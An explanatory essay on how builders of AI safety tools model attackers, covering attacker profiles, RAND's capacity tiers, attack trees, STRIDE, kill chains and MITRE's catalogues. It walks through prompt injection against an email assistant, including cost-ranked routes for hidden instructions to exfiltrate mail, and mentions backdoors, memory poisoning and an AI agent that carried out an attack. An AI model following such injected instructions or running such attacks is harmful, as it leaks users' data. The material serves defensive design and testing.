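# How builders of AI safety and security tools model the attacker

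## What is an attacker model, and which AI safety tools depend on one?

An attacker model, which security engineers usually call a threat model, describes who might attack a system, what they want, what access, knowledge and resources they have, and what counts as success. Engineers wrote attacker models for ciphers and banks long before chatbots existed. Builders of AI safety tools need them because a safeguard (any measure to stop or limit misuse) works against some attackers but not others.

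Suppose a team is adding a filter to a chatbot to block dangerous requests. A curious teenager will probably paste in a jailbreak (an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse), fail a few times and lose interest. A list of known jailbreaks would stop most of these attempts. A fraud gang wants thousands of convincing messages a day, can open new accounts as fast as the team closes them, and will move to a competitor's model if this one gets too expensive to fool. The team might do better against the gang by watching accounts and payments than by lengthening the list. A state intelligence service may not bother with the filter, since it can try to steal the model and run it without one. The team can't just prepare for the worst of these attackers, because a filter strict enough to frustrate a professional will also refuse many legitimate requests from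 people such as nurses and novelists.

Ross Anderson writes in *Who is the Opponent?*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, that identifying the likely opponents is one of an engineer's first jobs, because nobody can protect a complex system against every threat and still have it do useful work at a reasonable cost. He also asks how certain the engineer is of the answer and how it might change over the system's lifetime. For example, a chatbot faces new attackers if it gains access to its users' email a year after launch.

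### The parts of a threat model

Some published threat models are only a few lines long. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a study of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), describes a defender who owns an application and has put a secret in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. The attacker is a user who can send any message through the chat window, switch languages, spread an attempt over several turns and react to refusals, but cannot see the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training. The attack succeeds when the exact secret appears in a response.

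The goal there is clear, but access needs a more careful description because an attacker may have something other than a chat window. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four kinds of access: sending queries, changing documents or web pages that the model will read, inserting training data, and altering the model itself. Knowledge is separate from access, since someone with only a chat window may still have read a leaked description of the filter. Researchers call an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs "black-box" and one who sees everything, including the weights, "white-box".

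An attacker's resources tend to get the least attention. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence (one interaction or a sustained campaign), but not by money or skill. The secret-leaking study excludes cost from its scope. An attacker profile is the part of a threat model that covers such things as skill, money and time. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators of advanced models routinely leave this profile implicit or inconsistent.

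The success condition determines which outcomes a test counts as successful attacks. The secret-leaking study requires the exact string, so a program can score every reply without human judgement. But a reply that spelled the secret backwards would not count, even though a real thief could use it.

A threat model also states what a system does not protect against. The secret-leaking study excludes instructions hidden in web pages, jailbreaks for harmful content, and real credentials. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, want such exclusions to be complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can read a short section and tell whether the system covers it. They admit that this goal is complex and will take time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes the more modest recommendation that developers turn a usage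 rule ("users may not do this") into a requirement on the safeguards ("safeguards must prevent users from doing this"), then write down which attackers they considered and what they assumed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants companies to add the stages of the attack and an estimate of the damage.

### The tools and their assumptions

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker. A vulnerability scanner automates part of this by sending many prepared attacks to a model and reporting which succeed, so the people who prepare the attacks also decide which kind of attacker is modelled. A researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and concluded that a tool's technical design amounts to a built-in threat model. garak, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, comes with a fixed set of attacks, centred on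 oddly formatted prompts that get a model to drop its earlier instructions. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, requires testers to supply their own data, so they largely decide which attacker to model. CSET compares choosing a tool to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. A team with lockpicks will find weak locks but learn little about whether someone could talk a clerk into opening the door.

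According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), companies can buy red teaming suited to most attackers, often at a high price, but it gives little assurance against the most capable states.

A runtime filter runs while people are using the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, describes classifiers that output a probability of harm and detectors that use the model's internal activations. The builder of a filter has to guess where the attack will arrive and how many tries the attacker gets. For example, screening only the user's messages, and judging each one alone, makes sense if the attacker is the user and won't spread a request over several messages.

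Builders of file scanners assume a different attacker, one who publishes a tampered model and waits for developers to download it. The scanner checks the file for malicious code before anyone loads it, but the attack may be in the model's weights instead. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who train a backdoor into a model, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, and they cite research in which backdoors survived later safety training. They write that ordinary scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that detecting this kind of tampering requires new approaches.

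A capability gate is a rule that withholds a model, a function or an action until someone meets a stated condition. The best-known gates are in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Zhang describes their logic as if-then, meaning that if a model's measured capabilities cross a threshold, the company applies safeguards it named in advance. Crossing a lower threshold may limit the model to verified users, while crossing a higher one may keep it from public release, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* ties the release decision to particular threat scenarios. If tests indicate that a model would contribute substantially to one of them, its release depends on safeguards.

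A gate's threshold depends on how skilled the attacker is assumed to be, since a novice may gain a lot from an explanation that an expert could have written. The usefulness of checking customers' identities also depends on the assumed attacker, because it only stops attackers who cannot pass for legitimate customers.

Most of these safeguards are lost with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Attackers can disable outside filters and train away the model's refusals in private, and the developer cannot recall the files, as Zhang points out. The release decision is the last point at which the developer has control, so mistakes in its threat model are hard to fix afterwards.

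### Users, third parties and accidents

Shah and colleagues group risks partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, which includes jailbreaks, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm. In their example of a mistake, which involves no adversary, an AI system running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them. This works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. In one of CSET's examples, an AI assistant at a company can read and send email, and hidden instructions get it to send the company's private data to an attacker. An employee who asks such an assistant to go through the inbox has done nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues note that in many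 cases the user is the one harmed.

Misuse and prompt injection call for different defenses. Against misuse, a team can screen requests and ban accounts. Banning doesn't help against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. The team has to check incoming material and limit what the model can do after reading it, for instance by splitting the work between models with different permissions. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which tests AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions), covers both kinds of attacker. The malicious user gets a limited sequence of messages, while the malicious publisher may edit only one piece of outside content and the user's harmless task stays fixed.

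Researchers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues call it "direct" when the attacker is the user and "indirect" when the attacker is a third party. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, use "prompt injection" when users write prompts that get past a chatbot's content filters. Reserving the term for attacks by third parties avoids the confusion, but anyone reading a scanner's results should check which attacker its maker had in mind.

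"Threat model" is also used more loosely, for cases with no attacker. CSET applies the term to a chatbot that gives false legal advice to people who don't know better. The harm can be serious, since a court may fine someone who relies on the advice. But Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws that arise without an attacker out of their taxonomy, and testing provides a good reason to treat such flaws separately.

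### Why tests on ordinary users are not enough

Ordinary testing works well for accidental failures. A team can test the system with typical users, count the failures, fix them and repeat. In his 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, Bruce Schneier calls a machine that suffers random faults "Murphy's computer". He contrasts it with "Satan's computer", a phrase he takes from Anderson and Roger Needham for a machine that an intelligent and malicious adversary keeps trying to make fail in the worst way at the worst time.

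Suppose, for illustration, that a filter misses one harmful request in 10,000, at random. A trial with a few thousand ordinary users, hardly any of whom ask for anything harmful, will probably find no failures. An attacker with a script can send 10,000 variations of one request. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. With 46,000 attempts, it is about 99%. Real attackers may need far fewer attempts because they can learn from each refusal, and they can reuse or sell any attack that works.

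Shah and colleagues call it naive to conclude that outsiders can't get harm out of a model because the developer's own staff can't, since an outsider might put in much more effort. They propose to compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a filter with loosened thresholds. How large the advantage should be depends on how much effort the real attacker would make, so the test still needs a threat model.

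Part of the difficulty is that the defender has to cover every path, because an attacker needs only one. For a chatbot, these paths might include rare languages, very long conversations and uploaded files. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very powerful but quickly fail against a type of attack their designers had not foreseen.

I̶t is possible to make too much of this, though.

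Layered safeguards reduce the attacker's advantage, because an attacker who faces trained refusals, a filter and account monitoring has to beat all of them in the same attempt. On a hosted model, the provider can also see failed attempts. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger the monitors, and the attacker in the example above would have to collect thousands of refusals without anyone noticing. With an open-weight model, the attempts are private and require only computing time, so the attacker's advantage is much greater.

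### Kerckhoffs's principle

The team with the chatbot filter also has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows about the filter. Cryptographers have had a standard answer since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key should have to stay secret, because it is small and easy to change, while the cipher's design is large, known to many people and slow to replace.

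An AI filter has no obvious equivalent of the key. A builder who follows the principle can still ask whether the filter would work against an attacker who had read its documentation, knew its threshold and could practise on a copy. If it wouldn't, the protection depends on a secret that a careless employee or a patient attacker could expose.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about what to assume an attacker knows, and it does not require anyone to publish everything. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it. Published tests often give the attacker less information than the principle assumes. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, for example, the target's safety logic stays hidden. An attack that succeeds without that information is good evidence of a weakness, but a failed attack is poor evidence of strength, because a better-informed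 attacker might have succeeded.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, go further and use a game-theoretic model to prove that secrecy can make a system less safe. Hackers in the model choose which system to examine, and their chance of being first to find a flaw depends on their skill relative to the others examining it. Good hackers report flaws for repair, while bad hackers exploit them and usually gain more by doing so. Closed systems take more effort to examine, which deters good hackers more than bad ones. In equilibrium, a closed system's flaws are therefore more likely than an open system's to be found first by someone who will exploit them. The proof assumes a substantial number of hackers, including at least some good ones who can examine open systems without effort.

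The result also depends on reported flaws being fixed. That is a reasonable assumption for a filter on a company's own servers, which the company can update for everyone. It doesn't fit open-weight models well, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

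## How do builders describe the attacker they are designing against?

A developer testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has to decide who that person is. A first-year student would need help with nearly everything, while a trained virologist might only want a second opinion on a plan, so a test on students shows little about how much the model would help virologists. Testers can interpret a label like "sophisticated" differently, so researchers have tried to replace such labels with explicit scales.

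### Zhang's six attributes

In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes a taxonomy that splits the attacker profile into six attributes, each with four or five tiers. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Prompts existing products; runs their own copy of a model; builds tools and workflows around models; alters a model's weights; makes breakthroughs |
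| Prior domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can do the work and fix problems alone; has mastered the field |
| Organisation | One to four people doing everything; 4–12 with an informal leader; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 under central command; 100 or more with institutional memory |
| Infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources that someone else controls; their own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities |
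| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

An attacker's domain knowledge is what they know about biology or hacking without help from AI, while their technical sophistication is their skill with AI itself. Their infrastructure is what they already have, and their money determines what else they could buy.

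A profile takes one tier (or a range) from each row, often high in some rows and low in others. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone, with months to spare and a university laboratory but under $1,000 and little experience with AI. Another is a gang of five criminals with decent AI skills, rented infrastructure and a moderate budget, who know little about their targets and want a quick payoff. These attackers would want different help from a model, though "moderately capable" could describe both. The microbiologist already has the knowledge and would mostly want help with planning, whereas the gang would want facts about its targets. A test that asks the model factual questions would therefore measure its usefulness to the gang much better than its usefulness to the microbiologist.

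Zhang drew the attributes from four earlier works on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, then looked for separate evidence to divide each one into tiers. For organisation, he adapted a model of terrorist groups that its author had applied to 254 cases. He based the knowledge tiers on theories of how people acquire skills, including the tacit knowledge that they can't get from reading. He divided infrastructure where the attacker's main constraint changes, from whether they can get access at all, to whether someone else can revoke it, to scale.

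The money tiers are based on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. There are few cases of such expensive attacks, and Zhang calls the top tier preliminary.

The time tiers have a weaker basis. For physical attacks, Zhang uses planning times from a database of American terrorism, but only 272 of its 1,360 cases include usable dates. For cyberattacks, he uses the time intruders spent inside a network before being noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. This excludes any preparation before they got in, which may have taken months. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both datasets as rough proxies.

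### Why fix the profile before testing?

Zhang wants developers to fill in all six rows before they run a test. If a model helps novices a great deal but experts hardly at all, a developer that never committed to a profile could test experts, find little effect and report that the model adds little risk. This could happen without any dishonesty, since experts are a natural choice for a hard biology test. Some researchers in medicine and economics create a similar problem by choosing what to report after seeing their data, and many journals in those fields ask for an analysis plan in advance.

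The other reason is to make results comparable. If one company measures how much its model helps undergraduates and another measures how much its model helps PhD biologists, readers may not notice that the results have different baselines. Zhang argues that companies worried about different attackers could still keep their own threat models, because a common vocabulary would only make their disagreement visible. He proposes that developers publish their profiles in their safety frameworks, explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched those profiles, and let an outside body check.

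This seems right to me, but Zhang only illustrates the taxonomy with invented profiles and doesn't run an evaluation with it.

 Whether two teams of evaluators would place the same attacker in the same tiers is an open question.

### RAND's five tiers

RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks attackers in five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The report is about stealing a model, which takes different skills from misusing one through a chat window. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same tiers to the theft of research secrets.

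| Tier | People | Budget | Time | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
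| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The tiers describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one of them. According to the definitions, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. A developer worried about a foreign intelligence service therefore has to estimate how high a priority its model is for that service.

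A single scale lets RAND match each tier of attacker to a level of security, but some attackers don't fit the scale well. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and no hacking skill, yet RAND puts this person in OC3 alongside a ten-person crime syndicate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the grouping because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. A company that takes OC3 to mean only outside hackers could therefore spend its money on the wrong defences.

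### The STIX vocabulary

Security analysts already had a vocabulary for attackers in STIX, a format that the standards body OASIS publishes for sharing information about cyber threats. Zhang counts twelve types of attacker in it, such as criminal and terrorist, and seven roles, such as director and sponsor. STIX also has seven levels of sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. An attacker at the strategic level can influence supply chains to introduce vulnerabilities.

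STIX keeps skill separate from resources. *Threat Actor Sophistication*, its list of skill levels, explains that a brilliant attacker may have very little money, while an unskilled one may have the resources of a crime ring. Neither attacker fits naturally on RAND's scale. Zhang also separates skill from resources, and he bases his tiers of AI skill on STIX's progression from using other people's tools to discovering new weaknesses.

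STIX is less useful for planning a test. Analysts use it mainly to record attackers they have evidence about, linking them to malware, infrastructure and targets. The tag "expert" is adequate for such a record, but an evaluator can't use it to decide how many people to recruit or how much to spend.

### What developers publish

Zhang also collected every description of an attacker in the frontier safety frameworks of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The most precise is from Magic, a small AI company, and is specific enough for an evaluator to build a test from. In Magic's cyberattack scenario, the attacker has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million of computing power.

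Others specify only the attacker's education. Amazon describes a moderately skilled cyberattacker as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's example of a medium-skilled actor is someone with a "STEM education". A science graduate could therefore count as a novice under OpenAI's definition and as medium-skilled under Microsoft's.

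Some labels have no definition. Microsoft's cyber section refers to a "low-skilled actor", and Meta refers to "low and moderate skill actors" and to groups with "extensive resources". Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", but it also uses RAND's scale, and considers the actors who would gain most from AI help with such weapons unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the OC3 level. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either kind of harm, and Anthropic and xAI describe none for cyberattacks.

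Zhang points out that several of these companies also promise realistic tests. Meta, for instance, wants to model competent adversaries and account for their money, computing power and laboratory access. Such a promise is hard to check without knowing how much money or what kind of laboratory the company has in mind. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no descriptions of the attacker, even though they can't withdraw a model after release.

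At least two companies have revised their frameworks or started to since the survey. Zhang used version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the company had reached version 3.4 by July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes. Zhang quotes "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" for that threshold, so the quotation may no longer be current. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

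### A novice and an expert team

A developer testing whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon might write profiles of two attackers. One is a lone novice, untrained in biology, who has an ordinary chatbot account, a few thousand dollars and a month. The other is a team of eight, made up of experienced biologists and an engineer who can retrain a model. The team has its own laboratory, $5 million and more than a year.

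To test how much a model helps the novice, the developer can recruit people without a biology background, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and compare their results on harmless or purely written tasks. Zhang describes a March 2026 study of this kind by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. The study doesn't show how much AI would help the expert team, whose members might have answered many of the questions unaided.

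Testing the team's profile requires postdoctoral biologists and someone who can alter the model to work together over many sessions. Such people are scarce and expensive, so the developer will probably test only a few teams and get a noisier result.

The length of the test changes too. A month-long trial with novices is feasible, and Zhang advises leaving time for participants to get used to the setup, since an unfamiliar interface wouldn't stop a real attacker. Nobody will delay a release for over a year to give participants as much time as the expert team would have. Zhang suggests giving participants the parts of the task that the attacker could already do, so that the test concentrates on the steps where AI might make a difference. This saves time, but the evaluators have to guess correctly which steps those are.

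Zhang asks whether evaluators should count a model as successful if it succeeds once in five tries or once in 100. The number of tries matters a lot. If a model produces a sound answer to a difficult question 2% of the time, and the tries are independent, its chance of producing at least one sound answer is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, with five tries and 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, with 100.

But 100 answers help only someone who can pick out the good one. The expert team could discard most of the bad answers on sight and check others in its laboratory, while the novice might follow the first one that sounds plausible. If the evaluators give the novice 100 tries and let an expert grader pick the best, they have in effect given the novice the grader's expertise. Five tries for the novice and 100 for the team would be easier to defend, although a novice who used a second AI model to judge the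 answers should get more than five.

Some attackers are also better than any testers the developer can hire. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than those it could simulate through methods such as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company set out to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty's participants together, and met that goal in October with an automated system. Matching hundreds of bounty hunters is a demanding standard, but it doesn't establish that the system could match a state's full-time team.

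### Problems with profiles

The numbers in a profile can look more exact than they are. RAND warns that estimating a state's attack by its cost can mislead, because the state may already have tools it can reuse cheaply. An operation that would cost a newcomer $10 million might cost an intelligence service far less. RAND's experts also agreed much more about what attackers in the lower three tiers could do than about those in the top two.

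Zhang's matrix allows 12,500 different profiles (five attributes have five tiers each and one has four). A developer can test only a few, and the matrix doesn't show which are likely. Zhang deliberately describes capacities and leaves out identity, so the matrix doesn't cover the probably harder questions of how many people fit a profile and how many of them want to hurt anyone.

A list of attackers can also leave out whole groups of people. For his book on threat modelling, Adam Shostack catalogued every serious grouping of attackers he could find. In *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he writes that he later read about children getting around Apple's Screen Time limits and realised that all the lists had left out children and other family members. These include estranged and former partners, who are very hard to defend against.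 He gives the example of a phone's call history revealing a call to a domestic violence hotline, which can set off further abuse.

Shostack concludes that designers shouldn't start from a list of attackers. His example, a former partner, is a serious problem for makers of consumer products. A former partner with little money and no special skill would sit near the bottom of most of Zhang's rows, but might know the victim's password and read months of saved chatbot conversations. The objection is weaker for biological weapons, where knowledge and equipment do limit what most people can attempt, but a developer could still use it as a reason to check whether its list includes anyone with unusual access.

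Attacker profiles can also become outdated. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can now create threats they previously could not. If so, one person with $1,000 may be able to do things that RAND's experts in 2024 considered work for a professional. The definition of OC1 would still fit that person, but the security measures matched to it could be too weak. RAND presented its feasibility scores as estimates for that time and expected some to change substantially.

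Zhang's attributes should go out of date somewhat more slowly, because he measures the knowledge a person has without AI and uses the test to measure what the model adds. The comparison group still goes out of date. In 2026, a novice without the new model can use an older one or download an open-weight model, so a control group limited to internet search may exaggerate what the new model adds.

Novices may also not be the attackers to worry about most. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. This is a good reason to test with trained biologists as well as undergraduates, although it doesn't prove that the scientists wanted a weapon, and the cases a company catches may differ from those it misses.

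## How do builders work out what an attacker will try?

A team that expects five criminals with a month and $50,000 to spend still has to work out what those criminals would do. Brainstorming is a reasonable start, but people tend to remember attacks they have read about and miss duller ones. Security engineers have several methods for searching more thoroughly, which start from the attacker's goal, a diagram of the system, or records of earlier attacks.

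### Attack trees

Builders can draw an attack tree, a method Schneier described in *Attack Trees* (1999). They write the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to achieve it underneath, then break each of those down in turn. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe, and a thief could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or tamper with the installation. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the thief has to both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it.

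The team then estimates the cost of each item at the bottom. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its parts. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Paying the person who knows the combination more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then be hiring thugs to threaten that person, for $60,000.

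The type of attacker determines which branches of an attack tree matter. Schneier notes that organised criminals may be willing to go to jail, while bored graduate students studying a system usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

He advises giving the finished tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this for months if necessary, but admits that the team may still forget an attack. The team's numerical estimates are another weakness. In *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends blog, Adam Shostack complains about guidance that has readers estimate how likely an attack is when they may know no more than its authors do. Estimates for AI systems can also go out of date quickly. An expert may spend a week finding a jailbreak, but once someone posts it online, other attackers can use it without doing that work.

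### A tree for an email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read their email, answer questions about it and send messages. The team is worried about an outsider who can email any employee but has no access to the company's network, and who wants to read a confidential message. A small tree, with invented costs, might look like this:

- Read a confidential message (any one of these)
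  - Steal an employee's password: $2,000
  - Use the assistant (all of these)
    - Get an email with hidden instructions into the inbox: $10
    - Find wording that the model will follow: $300
    - Get the message out (either of these)
      - The assistant emails it to the attacker: $0
      - The assistant puts it in a link that the employee clicks: $100

Going through the assistant costs $10 + $300 + $0 = $310, so it is much cheaper than stealing a password.

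The team can now test the assistant by putting a fake secret in a test mailbox, sending that mailbox emails with different hidden instructions, and counting how often the secret reaches an address they control. They should also record how often the model follows the instructions without leaking the secret, since a later change to the assistant could create a new way for data to leave.

Based on the tree, the team also bars the assistant from sending anything outside the company until the employee approves the message. If employees read what they approve, the attacker loses the free way to get information out, but the cost of the attack rises only to $410 because the attacker can still use a link. The team therefore adds a filter rule that removes links to outside websites from any answer the assistant writes after reading outside mail. If both measures hold, the cheapest attack left is through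 the $2,000 password, and the company would do better to improve its logins than to keep working on the assistant.

Neither measure requires the company to recognise hidden instructions. That is an advantage, because Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, considers prompt injection "currently unsolvable".

### STRIDE

An attack tree covers only the goals that somebody thought of. With STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg proposed to Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products* (1999), a team starts from the product's design and doesn't need an attacker profile. Engineers usually draw a diagram of the components and the data that passes between them, then check each part for six kinds of threat. For the email assistant, they might find these:

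| Threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger's email appears to come from the chief executive |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An email alters the notes that the assistant keeps between sessions |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | No log shows whether the employee or the assistant sent a message |
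| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The assistant quotes one employee's mail to another |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of long attachments uses up the assistant's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A stranger's text directs an assistant that has the employee's permissions |

The tampering example is missing from the tree above. An email that changes the assistant's notes today could affect what it does next week, after the employee has deleted the email.

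STRIDE produces a list of threats but doesn't rank them, and a team that checks one component at a time can miss an attack that crosses several. *Every Component Passed Its Review*, a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, describes a flaw of this kind in an email assistant, which Microsoft has since fixed. The email intake, the document retrieval, the call to the model and the connections to other tools had each passed review, but the attack succeeded through a series of steps that the system allowed. Kohnfelder and Garg warned that some attacks have several steps, but their six categories don't help find the sequence. Christian Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends tracing how malicious input spreads through an AI agent, then drawing attack trees for the most dangerous chains.

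STRIDE also has no obvious category for a chatbot that tells an authorized user how to make a poison. Shostack's PHANTOM-B is a similar checklist for the parts of a system that use a language model. It adds threats such as prompt injection, flawed training data and over-reliance on the model's output, many of which involve no attacker. Shostack still recommends STRIDE for the whole system.

### The kill chain

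The kill chain describes a single attack from beginning to end. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, bases it on their work at the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose incident team tracked intrusions from 2004 to 2010. The intruder researches a target (reconnaissance), packs malicious code into a file such as a PDF (weaponization), sends it (delivery) and gets the code to run (exploitation). The code sets up lasting access (installation) and opens a channel back to the intruder (command and control). The intruder can pursue their goal, usually stealing data (actions on objectives), only after these steps.

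Defenders reconstruct each intrusion, including failed ones, and list their defences at each phase in a grid. The empty cells show where to invest. In one example, defenders stop an attack at delivery in December and discover that it used a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruder changes the packaging and delivery but reuses the exploit, and a defence at another phase stops the attack.

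Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage, because blocking one step of an attack is enough to stop it. This is compatible with the usual warning that an attacker needs only one way in. In an attack tree, the attacker needs to complete only one path, so the defender has to block every path but can block each one at any step.

The method works best if intruders reuse tools because new ones are expensive. AI may weaken that assumption by making new tools cheap enough to write for every attack.

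*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adapts the kill chain to applications built on language models and divides an attack into seven steps. Its review of 36 incidents found that early attacks involved three of the steps, while recent ones involved five. A team that tries only to stop the initial injection therefore misses several later chances to stop the attack. The kill chain is less useful for modeling the would-be poisoner, who has no malicious code to deliver and does most of the work away from the computer.

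### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, a US research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders have done. It grew out of exercises in which one MITRE team imitated known attackers on part of the organisation's network while another tried to detect them. As Strom, Applebaum and colleagues explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018), the catalogue separates tactics, which are an intruder's short-term goals, from techniques, which are ways to achieve them. For example, "credential access" is a tactic, and copying stored passwords from a computer's memory is a technique. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version for company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, which are more specific.

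A red team can look up a known group in ATT&CK and imitate its techniques, and defenders can check which techniques they would notice. Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Intruders often run a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings, but technicians run it too, so an alert for every use would overwhelm analysts. Those alerts would also miss intruders who get the same information in other ways.

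ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent catalogue for attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 version. Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The two new ones are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy to practise on. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

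For the email assistant, a team could go through ATLAS and check whether the outsider could use each technique. The entry on poisoning an agent's memory covers the altered notes. The team could also look for techniques that many attacks share, as MITRE did in February 2026 after incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Blocking one of these "chokepoints" closes many attack paths at once.

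A catalogue can miss what makes an attack dangerous, even when it contains every technique the attacker used. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The attacker with the highest possible risk score had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Unlike them, this attacker had an AI agent chain the techniques together and carry out much of the operation, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. MITRE added some AI-enabled techniques in October.

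### Microsoft's ontology

Microsoft's AI Red Team has tested more than 100 AI products and needed a common way to describe what it found. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the team's ontology, a list of what every description should contain: the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness and the impact. The team takes its tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can.

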